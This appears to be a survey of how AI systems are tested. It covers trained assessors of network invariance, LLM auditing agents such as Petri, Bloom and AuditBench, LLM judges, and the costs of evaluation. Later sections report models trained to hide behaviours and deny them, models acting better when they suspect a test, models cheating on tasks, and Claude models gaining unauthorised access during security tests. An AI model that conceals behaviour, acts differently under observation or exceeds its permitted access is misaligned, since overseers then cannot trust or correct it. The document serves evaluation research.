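The simplest assessor is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A tree with two questions could reproduce the specialists' verdicts on the twelve networks with similar robust accuracies. Six of them have a discontinuity above 1.1 in the matrix for the largest activations in the second-to-last convolutional layer, and the specialists rejected all six. Of the remaining six, only network 1 has an asymmetry above 0.02 in the matrix for average activations in the last convolutional layer. The specialists rejected it and passed the other five.

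These two questions reproduce all twelve verdicts, including the one on network 17, the hard case. But such questions are easy to find after seeing the answers, and Liao and colleagues published these features partly because the features pick out unusual networks.

A random forest makes the method less dependent on a few lucky questions. It trains many trees, each on a random sample of the networks, and outputs the majority verdict. Liao and colleagues chose trees because their collection was small, because people can follow how a tree reaches its verdict, and because combining many trees tends to limit the damage from wrong labels. The forest was the most accurate version, but it is much harder to follow than a single tree.

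### Accuracy against a tuned pass mark

Each test used 150 networks. The researchers trained the assessor on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest, rotating the thirds so that each served once as the test set. They repeated this procedure ten times. For comparison, they also used the training networks to find the best pass mark on robust accuracy. The table shows how often each method matched the specialists' majority verdict. The first column of figures, calculated from the paper's counts, shows what a program would score by always giving the more common verdict.

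| Test | Commoner verdict | Pass mark | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, colour photographs | 56.0% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 91.3% |
| Rotation, handwritten digits | 57.3% | 83.3% | 82.9% | 87.7% |
| Brightness, colour photographs | 52.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| Size, colour photographs | 62.7% | 78.7% | 91.3% | 94.7% |

On rotated photographs, the forest's verdict differed from the majority's for 13 of the 150 networks, and the pass mark's differed for 35. The forest's advantage was much smaller on digits, where a single tree did no better than the pass mark. Liao and colleagues leave open whether the network design, the digits or the assessor's training caused the difference.

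The extra features alone don't explain the forest's advantage. Linear regression, which adds up the 80 features with a fixed weight for each, scored between 68% and 79%, about the same as the pass mark on the size test and worse on the other three. The features help only if the assessor can combine them more flexibly, for example by checking asymmetry only when discontinuity is low.

The pass mark is also a fairly weak baseline, because dividing robust accuracy by upright accuracy gave a better match on the twelve networks. The forest may well beat this rule too, but *ML4ML* compares the forest only with robust accuracy.

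The researchers also tested the forest and the pass mark on all 450 networks trained on colour photographs, most of which were not invariant to the change under test. The forest's lead over the pass mark shrank to about five points. It scored 97.8% against 92.2% on rotation, 97.3% against 93.1% on brightness, and 99.0% against 92.8% on size.

Both methods score higher here partly because the mix is lopsided. If the 66 rotation-invariant networks in the balanced test were the only ones among the 450, a program that rejected every network would score 85%. Although the forest's lead is smaller here, it did relatively better on rotation, making 28% as many errors as the pass mark did, compared with 37% in the balanced test.

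### What the specialists knew and the assessor did not

The specialists had training records to help them read the unfamiliar matrices, but Liao and colleagues withheld the records from the assessor because they think a test should not rely on them. The assessor therefore had to reproduce verdicts based partly on information it lacked.

Some of the assessor's errors may come from the specialists' verdicts it is scored against. If the specialists rejected a network only because its training range was too narrow, an assessor that passed it would be marked wrong, even though it could be right by the formal definition.

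In other cases the training may leave traces in the matrices, as it seems to have done with network 17. The assessor can then match the specialists by detecting signs of that training, which is not quite the same as measuring invariance. Training a second assessor on verdicts given without the records could separate the two. Liao has already collected such verdicts for the thesis, from the two professionals who judged the 600 networks from the test results alone.

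### The assessor compared with one expert

An accuracy of 91% means 91% agreement with the majority vote of three specialists. The forest's agreement with that majority, converted to kappa, is about 0.82 for rotated photographs, 0.75 for digits, 0.83 for brightness and 0.89 for size. The specialists' kappas were mostly higher, at 0.871 to 0.927, but each specialist's vote counted towards the majority.

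A fairer comparison would be with a fourth expert whose vote did not count toward the majority. The study had no such expert, but we can estimate how one would have done, because any two specialists disagreed on about 10% of the networks. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the collection, a fourth expert of the same standard would match the majority on about 94% of networks. If they disagreed only because about a fifth of the networks were so ambiguous that experts were in effect guessing, the figure would be about 90%. The forest averaged 91% over the four tests, so it did roughly as well as another specialist might have.

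Training on more networks of the same kind would probably not raise accuracy much. In one series of runs in the thesis, an assessor was right 77.5% of the time when trained on a tenth of the available networks, 87.0% with three tenths, and 88.0% with all of them. Liao and colleagues recommend a larger collection, which is expensive to build. It might help by adding variety, but it would not settle how to judge the networks on which the specialists disagreed.

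Agreement with the majority also can't reveal mistakes that the majority shared. Suppose 5% of the majority verdicts are wrong. An assessor that matches 91% of the majority verdicts could be right about as few as 86% of the networks, if it repeats all those mistakes, or as many as 96%, if it avoids them all. A model trained to imitate the majority is more likely to repeat mistakes that follow a pattern. If the guideline wrongly required a certain training range, for example, the assessor would learn the same bias wherever the range shows up in the matrices.

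### Backgrounds

In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and colleagues trained an assessor to grade networks as invariant, borderline or not invariant to changes in a picture's background. They trained it on two thirds of the 250 networks that three annotators had graded, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The assessor, a random forest, matched the majority grade 79.7% of the time, compared with 64.4% for grades based on worst-case accuracy. Always answering "not invariant" would have scored 47%.

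The forest's kappa with the majority was 0.649, within the range of 0.591 to 0.651 for pairs of annotators. The researchers take this as a sign that the process can be fully automated with sufficient accuracy. The comparison favours the assessor, though, because the majority verdict of three annotators is usually more stable than the verdict of one. Whether 80% accuracy is sufficient depends on the use, since one network in five still gets the wrong grade.

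The result also depends on the type of assessor. Liao tried three settings for the step that smooths the background results into a regular grid. The forest scored between 78.7% and 79.7% with all three, but AdaBoost, which trains trees one after another and concentrates on earlier mistakes, scored 74.8% with one setting and 54.5% with another. The lower score is well below that of the simple rule based on worst-case accuracy. Liao concluded that the settings made no significant difference, which is true of the forest but not of AdaBoost.

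Liao also used Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs, to examine which features one of the forests used. The most influential were the mean of the matrix for the network's confidences and the share of its cells above a threshold. Both measure how large the differences are, not where they occur. This is a little surprising, because the argument for using matrices was that their patterns contain information that a single score lacks. A pass mark on the mean alone would be a useful comparison.

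### Sparse linear layers

Liao and Cheung proposed a different source of matrices, the sparse linear layers that helped two professionals agree with each other. The method compares the weights of simple classifiers, one for each rotation angle. Ordinary training is unsuitable for this, because repeated runs give different weights and the classifier typically keeps at least 60% of the features. A difference between two angles could then be an accident of training. To avoid this, the method minimises

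prediction error + λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × Σw² + α × Σ|w| ]

where w stands for the classifier's weights. The term in brackets penalises large weights, and its second half pushes many of them to exactly zero. The tester sets the balance between the two halves with α, and trains a series of classifiers with increasing values of λ, so that fewer and fewer features remain.

The associativity score compares merged classifiers with one trained on all the angles together. Liao found that the merged version was consistently more accurate in an example with five angles, so a mismatch may partly reflect how well each classifier trained, not only the network's invariance.

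In the thesis, people read the sparse-layer results and gave the verdicts. The matrices have the same format as the others, so a researcher could extract the same 16 features and train an assessor on them. But the professionals' better agreement is evidence about human readers and does not show how accurate such an assessor would be.

### The same verdict on the same measurements

Once trained, an assessor always gives the same verdict on the same 80 numbers, which no panel of experts can guarantee. Liao and colleagues have published their networks and data, so other testers could in principle share one assessor. If two laboratories instead train their own assessors on different experts' verdicts, the assessors may disagree as the experts would.

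The 80 numbers can also change with the test pictures. For one network, using only a tenth of the test pictures lowered the mean of the confidence matrix from 0.088 to 0.085, but raised discontinuity from 1.26 to 1.52 and asymmetry from 0.029 to 0.074. Two testers with small samples could therefore get different verdicts from the same assessor, particularly on networks near a boundary.

This had little effect on overall accuracy in *ML4ML*. When the researchers used one half of the test pictures to train the assessor and the other half to test it, the forest scored between 87.1% and 94.2%, almost the same as before. These scores don't show how often the verdict on an individual network changed.

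Another weakness is that discontinuity depends on the scale of a layer's activations, which is arbitrary. Doubling every activation in one layer would double the discontinuity of that layer's matrix, but the network would give exactly the same answers if an engineer also halved the weights that the next layer applies to those activations. For network 8, doubling the activations in the second-to-last convolutional layer would raise the discontinuity from 0.88 to 1.76 and change the two-question tree's verdict from "invariant" to "not invariant". An assessor that uses such features can therefore give different verdicts on networks that give identical answers.

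### Networks unlike those in the collection

Scale matters most when an assessor judges an unfamiliar design, whose activations may be much larger or smaller than those it was trained on. The published accuracies provide little evidence about this. Each test in *ML4ML* used a single design for both training and testing. The background collection included six designs, among them a vision transformer, but the random splits usually put networks of the same design in both the training and test sets. A stricter test would train the assessor on all designs but one, then measure how well it judges networks of the remaining design.

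The same researchers also made all the networks, many of them with deliberate faults. Another laboratory's networks may fail in ways the collection doesn't contain. The follow-up work on backgrounds came from the same group, so it extends the method but is not an independent replication. In the 2025 version, Liao and colleagues present the framework first as a way to help human analysts make informed decisions.

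Liao acknowledges that the method needs more validation across designs and datasets, and suggests using a larger collection of networks trained on ImageNet. The networks for the rotation, brightness and size tests all worked on tiny images, so it is unclear whether the accuracies would hold for larger networks and more detailed photographs. Commercial models are harder still to assess, because even if the provider discloses confidences, a tester can calculate only 16 of the 80 features and would need a new assessor trained on those alone.

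## Language models as auditors and judges

Anyone can talk to a commercial language model without the internal readings that trained assessors need, and researchers now often have another language model do the talking. An auditing agent is a language model that devises tests, runs them on a target model and reports what it finds. Most of these agents look for behaviour such as deception or flattery rather than for invariance in the narrow sense, but the same questions of consistency and correctness arise.

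### From a concern to a score

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing agent, in October 2025. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. For example, the researcher might test whether an assistant that manages a company's email would hide a mistake from its user. One model, the auditor, turns the instruction into a scenario and talks to the target, the model being tested. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls, such as an inbox search. A third model, the judge, then scores and summarises the target's behaviour, according to Anthropic.

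The auditor chooses each message after reading the last reply, so this is automated ad hoc testing. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different message, so the tester has to decide how to score the resulting branches. If the target tells a lie in one of four branches, the tester could count the audit as a failure, as a quarter of a failure, or as a pass because the target was honest in the final branch.

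Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each target, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and once with GPT-5.1. Three judges from different companies scored all 362 transcripts per target. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are largely arbitrary, because they depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour. Comparisons between targets are more meaningful. The announcement gives no figures for how often the judges agreed with each other or with people. Each auditor ran each seed only once per target, so the results can't show how much a repeated run would differ.

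Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the target, so users can adjust each independently. An add-on called Dish runs the test inside the real software that surrounds a model in use. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company would control the tool. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the handover to May 2026.

### Measuring one behaviour

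Petri searches for problems, whereas its companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a known problem occurs. Bloom works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). A model first reads the researcher's description of a behaviour and works out what to look for. It then devises scenarios and plays them out with the target. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7.

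Running Bloom again with the same settings usually produces new scenarios. The researchers generated three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models and four behaviours, and failure rates generally varied little between sets. Individual scenarios were less stable, and when the researchers ran each one five times, those with middling scores could pass on one run and fail on another. A second run will therefore give a similar failure rate but possibly a different list of failures, as happened with the fixed rules in LLMorph.

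The results depended heavily on which model played out the scenarios. One target had secret instructions to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. Three of the models that ran the scenarios produced a gap of about six points between this target and an ordinary one. With GPT-5 the gap was one point, although the scenarios and the judge were the same. Two testers who differed only in which model they used to run the scenarios could therefore disagree about whether the target had the trait.

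Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with those people gave to 40 transcripts. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the judge and the people ranked the transcripts, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they think partly explains why both did well.

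A rank correlation can't show whether a judge is too harsh or too lenient. Suppose people give four transcripts scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the judge gives them 7, 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, but people scored only half of the transcripts at 7 or above, while the judge scored all of them that high. Gupta and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people best in the low and high groups.

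### Targets with known faults

Nobody knows how often an ordinary model flatters or deceives, so it is hard to tell whether an audit of one is right. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each show one of 14 chosen behaviours. One version invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

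Each behaviour has four versions, which makes 56 targets. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from 40,000 fictional documents describing it. Because the models readily confessed when asked, the researchers then trained them not to. One method had the model imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other, which also penalised confessions, worked better.

The auditing agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checked whether any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 audits. These are some of the success rates:

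| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

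In text completion, the agent gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual markers that separate user from assistant. The target may then reveal things it would hide as an assistant. The technique worked in about 85% of audits of targets trained on documents but, by subtraction, in only about 31% of audits of targets trained on conversations. Nobody knows which kind of target better resembles a future commercial model, so the 58% does not predict how well such an agent would do in practice.

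An agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed on AuditBench, and every target had a fault to find. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents miss a fault, but not how often they would report one in a sound model.

### Consistent agents that miss the fault

The 16 repeats also make it possible to compare consistency with correctness. One target argues against specific laws on AI. The table shows how many audits of its easiest version found this behavior. It also shows the share of the 120 possible pairs of audits that had the same outcome, a figure that is not in the paper.

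| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour | Pairs with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 88% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 of 16 | 47% |
| Activation oracles | 14 of 16 | 77% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 15 of 16 | 88% |

The agent with no extra tool was as consistent as the best one because it nearly always missed the behaviour, so a laboratory that chose its auditing agent by repeatability alone could not tell the two apart. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable features, made the agent correct much more often but much less consistent. The researchers had used this target while developing their tools, so the success rates may be somewhat too high, but this doesn't affect the comparison of consistency.

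### Tools that worked alone but not for the agent

Some tools gave useful evidence when the researchers examined their output directly, yet didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent never used the text completion tool in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The helper model solved this by writing and running varied prompts automatically, which largely explains the difference in success rates between the table's rows.

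Some tools also distracted the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped with some behaviours. Agents that read them recognised the target that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for the agent that only chatted. But they recognised the target that withholds information to protect animals in 37 audits, compared with 60. Steering for honesty was worse, because the steered targets admitted to faults they didn't have.

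Finally, agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For the target that grows peppier, the Petri summaries directly described its rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery. Two human testers could also read the same transcript and name different faults, so better tools won't necessarily make verdicts agree.

### Invariance checks on the judge

The judge is also a model, so a tester can check whether its scores change when they shouldn't. Swapping the order of two answers is the clearest check, because order never affects which answer is better. If a judge picks the first answer both before and after the swap, its choice didn't depend on the answers. Length is harder to test because, as Chen and colleagues found, people often disagree about whether extra words change the meaning.

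In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 as judges of text about pictures and of pictures made from text prompts. They inserted errors into good outputs, for example by turning a red car blue or changing a 15% increase in population to 12%. People reviewed all the changed outputs and set aside those that deserved no lower score, such as paraphrases. The collection has over 4,000 changed outputs.

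The table gives the range over the four judges with the simplest instructions. The last column follows from the paper's figures.

| What the judge did | Errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scored one text | 32% to 44% | 50% to 57% |
| Chose between two texts | 13% to 23% | 82% to 87% |
| Scored one picture | 46% to 55% | 32% to 45% |
| Chose between two pictures | 32% to 36% | 65% to 80% |

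Judges missed far fewer errors when they compared two outputs, and Khan and colleagues recommend this method, but the last column gives a reason for caution. Gemini correctly preferred the original text to one with an error 87% of the time, but when the change was harmless, it still failed to treat the two texts as equal 85% of the time. A judge that prefers the original almost regardless of the change will miss few errors, but it will also penalise many sound answers. Some of the harmless changes were failed attempts to insert an error, so they may have made the text slightly less precise and given the judge some reason for its preference.

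Earlier work had found that judges showed position bias and favored long answers and their own output. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders to offset position bias, so their results don't show how large the effect of order is in these four models.

They did test rewording another way, by giving the judge a correct answer to compare with and then replacing it with a paraphrase. Gemini's miss rate for text rose from 15.1% to 18.8%, and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. Giving the judge more time to reason did not reliably help. In its explanation, a judge sometimes pointed out an error but still gave full marks.

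### A judge can be consistent and biased

A judge that always preferred the first of two answers would give the same verdict every time if the order stayed the same, so repeating the comparison would not reveal this bias. Gupta and colleagues had several judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score, while GPT-5 often did. Despite Sonnet 4's consistency, Opus 4.1 matched people best.

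The difference between the two kinds of error is easy to see in a formula. Suppose a judge's score is off by a constant bias b, plus a random error with standard deviation s that changes from run to run. If a tester averages n runs, the average squared error is

b² + s²/n.

With b and s both equal to one point, a single run has an average squared error of 2. Averaging twenty-five runs reduces it only to 1.04, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias. Averaging one run from each of two judges reduces it to 1.00 if their biases are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low. If their biases have a correlation of 0.8, the error is 1.40, only slightly better than the 1.50 from running one judge twice.

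In line with this pattern, Apollo Research (2026) reports that averaging scores from several companies' models consistently beat running one model several times, and that two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. Anthropic's models gave very similar judgements, so adding a second one may have helped little. Agreement between two judges from the same family is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

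### When the target suspects a test

An audit is only useful if the target behaves roughly as it would in real use. Language models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that recognises one may behave better than usual. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Measuring this is an invariance check that varies the model's belief.

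Models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in AISI's tests a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5, but it measures something narrower and also depends on a judge. According to cheema, an agent with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and the judge then decided whether suspicion of a test had shaped a substantive choice.

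An audit can be almost useless if the model usually considers that it might be in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't consider this and never when it does. If it considers the possibility in 96% of 1,000 audits, it might misbehave only in the other 40, and on average it does so in two. The audit would report a failure rate of 0.2% for a model that fails 5% of the time in use. This is a worst case, since a model may consider the possibility of a test and carry on as normal. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

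The effect is hard to estimate because a tester can't simply switch off a model's suspicion the way they can rotate a photograph by 12 degrees. Comparing transcripts with and without signs of suspicion doesn't isolate the effect either. The scenarios that arouse suspicion often offer an obvious opportunity to do harm, so the two groups differ in more than suspicion.

Researchers have mostly tried to make the audits more realistic. For Petri 2.0, they rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that flags implausible messages before the target sees them. Together, these changes cut test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Several targets also took fewer surprising actions unprompted. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities had become so inconspicuous that some targets missed them. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded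 that these models were safer than they had seemed.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A measure of how well the audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate at which target models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about cheating, although at 32.8% a model could still recognise many of the audits.

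### The same verdict for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that the company's models might act on aims nobody intended. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. One limitation it lists is that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

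In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They leaned towards the same verdict, but mainly because they thought the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

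A measure of agreement such as kappa would count this as a match. But the two verdicts could differ on a more capable model, because METR's main reason for calling the risk low would weaken, while Anthropic could still cite its evidence on alignment. Readers need the reasons as well as the conclusion to judge whether the verdict applies to the next model.

The second opinion was not fully independent either. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so an error in the company's evidence could have misled both Anthropic and the reviewers. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

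METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thought it plausible that they already had.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to speak of verifying or auditing companies' claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, outside reviewers can add their judgement, but they have no agreed test to repeat.

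### What agents can cover and what people still check

Agents can read far more than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, carried out after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. One person spending five minutes on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to read them.

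Agents can also repeat an audit without remembering the answer, which human teams can't do once they know what the planted behaviour was. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. That success rate is higher than most in AuditBench, but four teams and one model are too few for a fair comparison.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a whole set, which contained a fourth incident. The search had relied on an agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is stronger evidence, but it still depends on the first scan having forwarded the right transcripts.

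People who review only the transcripts that an agent flagged will find its false alarms but not its misses. To estimate the misses, they have to sample the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 300 of these at random and find no incident, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% contain one. But 1% of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag is 4.7 million, so random reading is of little use when a single incident matters.

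Another approach is to test the agent on cases whose answers people already know. AISI did this with an automated monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. Staff refined the monitor to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. This test doesn't measure how well the monitor would find kinds of cheating that people had overlooked.

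People are also needed to interpret differences between models. Anthropic cautions that the different failure rates in one set of audits might partly reflect testers not having found the set-up most likely to make each model fail. Running the same agent again would reproduce the difference without showing whether this is the reason. A person would have to read the transcripts, think of a set-up more likely to make the model that failed less often fail, and try it.

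## The cost and logistics of testing many models

Both manual and automated checks require running the models, often a very large number of times. Applying one family of 31 transformations to 10,000 test pictures takes 310,000 runs per network, or 186 million for all 600 networks in the collection that Liao and colleagues built. These networks are tiny, so one graphics card might process 10,000 pictures a second and finish in about five hours. At 100 pictures a second, a plausible speed for a much larger network, the same number of runs would take about three weeks.

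The comparisons take very little computation by contrast. Each network has 465 pairs of transformations, but the tester can keep five numbers from every run, one for each variance matrix, and subtract them later instead of running the network again for each pair. For all 600 networks, that comes to 930 million numbers, which fit in less than 4 gigabytes. A tester who stores them can also change the range of angles, the score or the pass mark later without any new runs, unless the new range includes untested angles.

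### The same test on a language model

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Testing a model on 10,000 short texts in 31 versions each takes 310,000 calls. If each call uses 300 tokens of input and 50 of output, the test uses 93 million tokens of input and 15.5 million of output. The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, another OpenAI price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

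| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $341 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $1,364 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,364 |

Testing 600 models would cost about $10,000 at the lowest of these prices and $818,000 at the highest. OpenAI also has a half-price tier for some of its models.

The cost of a test depends heavily on output length as well as on the number of texts. If GPT-6.2 Astra writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the test costs about $26,000, nineteen times as much as without the reasoning, even though the answers don't get longer.

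Comparisons are no longer nearly free when the answers are free text and a second language model has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing. Comparing each changed version only with the original takes 300,000 judgements, which cost $540 at Astra's prices if each uses 200 input tokens and 5 output tokens. Comparing every pair takes 4.65 million judgements and costs $8,370, several times as much as generating the answers.

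### An agent that needs many calls per task

An agent may call its model dozens of times in one task, and each call normally includes everything that has happened so far. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens a call over 40 calls, the input is 1,000 tokens for the first call, 2,000 for the second and so on, for a total of 820,000. With 250 tokens of output per call, one attempt costs $6.96 at Astra's standard prices. A test of 100 tasks, each in 31 versions, takes 3,100 attempts and costs about $21,600.

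Prompt caching makes this much cheaper because the provider keeps text the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. For Astra, reusing text costs $0.40 per million tokens and storing new text costs $10 per million. If the cache works perfectly, an attempt costs $1.11 and the whole test about $3,450. That is still two and a half times the price of the test on short texts, and it covers 100 tasks instead of 10,000 texts.

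### What large projects have paid

Actual costs are of the same order. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs, each testing one agent on one benchmark, at about $46,000. It selected eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks, and testing one agent on all eight cost a median of roughly $800.

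Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article connected with the EvalEval Coalition, which collects evaluation results in a shared format, brings together costs from many projects. These are some of them:

| Evaluation | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model on 42 sets of questions and tasks | $85 to $10,926 for commercial models |
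| ScienceAgentBench | One agent, 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 to $77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, questions that need web search | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, repeating the work of 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

Costs vary widely partly because of the model's price and partly because of the program around it. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and program cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. A tester who doesn't know which combination to choose may pay about nine times as much as necessary. Prices also fall quickly (the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release), so past costs are more useful for comparing evaluations than for estimating what one would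 cost today.

Most of these figures cover one attempt per task. Eight attempts would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, but single attempts can overstate how well an agent performs. Hugging Face cites a case in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight. An invariance check multiplies the cost again because each task needs several versions. With five versions and eight attempts at each, the same leaderboard would cost $1.6 million.

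Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and tested a cheaper model instead. The project has since paused new model evaluations to concentrate on reliability.

### Skipping runs that cannot change the result

Before each model run, LaZ, Isychev and colleagues' extension of NOMOS, calculates the range of results still possible. If the rule holds across the whole range, or fails across the whole range, LaZ skips the remaining runs.

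In the spacecraft test, the program might have six wins from the hard start and two from the easy one after 15 of its 20 games. With three easy games left, it can win at most five from the easy start. It has therefore already broken the rule that it must do at least as well from the easy start as from the hard one, so LaZ skips the last five games.

The order of the runs also affects how many are needed. The digit test requires a model that reads the blurred copy correctly to read the sharp original correctly too. The model therefore passes if it gets the sharp digit right or the blurred one wrong, and either result makes the second run unnecessary. If a model is right on 98% of sharp digits and 60% of blurred ones, the tester can skip the second run in 98% of tests by starting with the sharp digit, but in only 40% by starting with the blurred one. LaZ tries the possible orders on a tenth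 of the tests and uses the fastest for the rest.

Isychev and colleagues tried this on 32 rules for seven models. LaZ found the same number of faults as NOMOS and ran 4% to 60% more tests per second on 31 of the rules, but was 2% slower on the other. The median gain was 33%, so the same tests take about a quarter less time. The share of runs skipped ranged from 4% for a program that controls a walking robot to 47% for the digit classifier. Each digit test takes two runs and the first is always necessary, so 47% is close to the maximum of 50%. Working out the ranges took a third of the total time for the digit classifier because the classifier itself is so fast, but that overhead hardly matters with a slow or expensive model.

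The simplest invariance check gains nothing from LaZ, because checking that two outputs are equal always requires both. A tester who uses 31 rotations and requires the right label at every angle can still save runs by stopping at a photograph's first error. Engstrom and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that misclassified 24% of photographs when they were upright and a further 31% at some other angle. For that network, stopping at the first error would save between 23% and 52% of the runs, depending on how early the errors turn up. But the tester would no longer know how well the network performs at each angle, and could not calculate a mean score or a variance matrix.

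### Choosing the most informative queries

A fairness audit can also save queries by choosing each one for the information it is likely to add. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimate how much a model's ranking accuracy differs between texts about two groups of people. For a toxicity detector, the accuracy for each group is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

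The method sends the audited model a few queries, then trains two small stand-in models that give roughly the same scores on them. It trains one to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If the gaps are 0.20 and 0.08, the estimate is 0.14, give or take 0.06. The method then sends the audited model the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, retrains both, and repeats this until the range is narrow enough.

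| Audited model | Target error | Queries, this method | Queries, balanced random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
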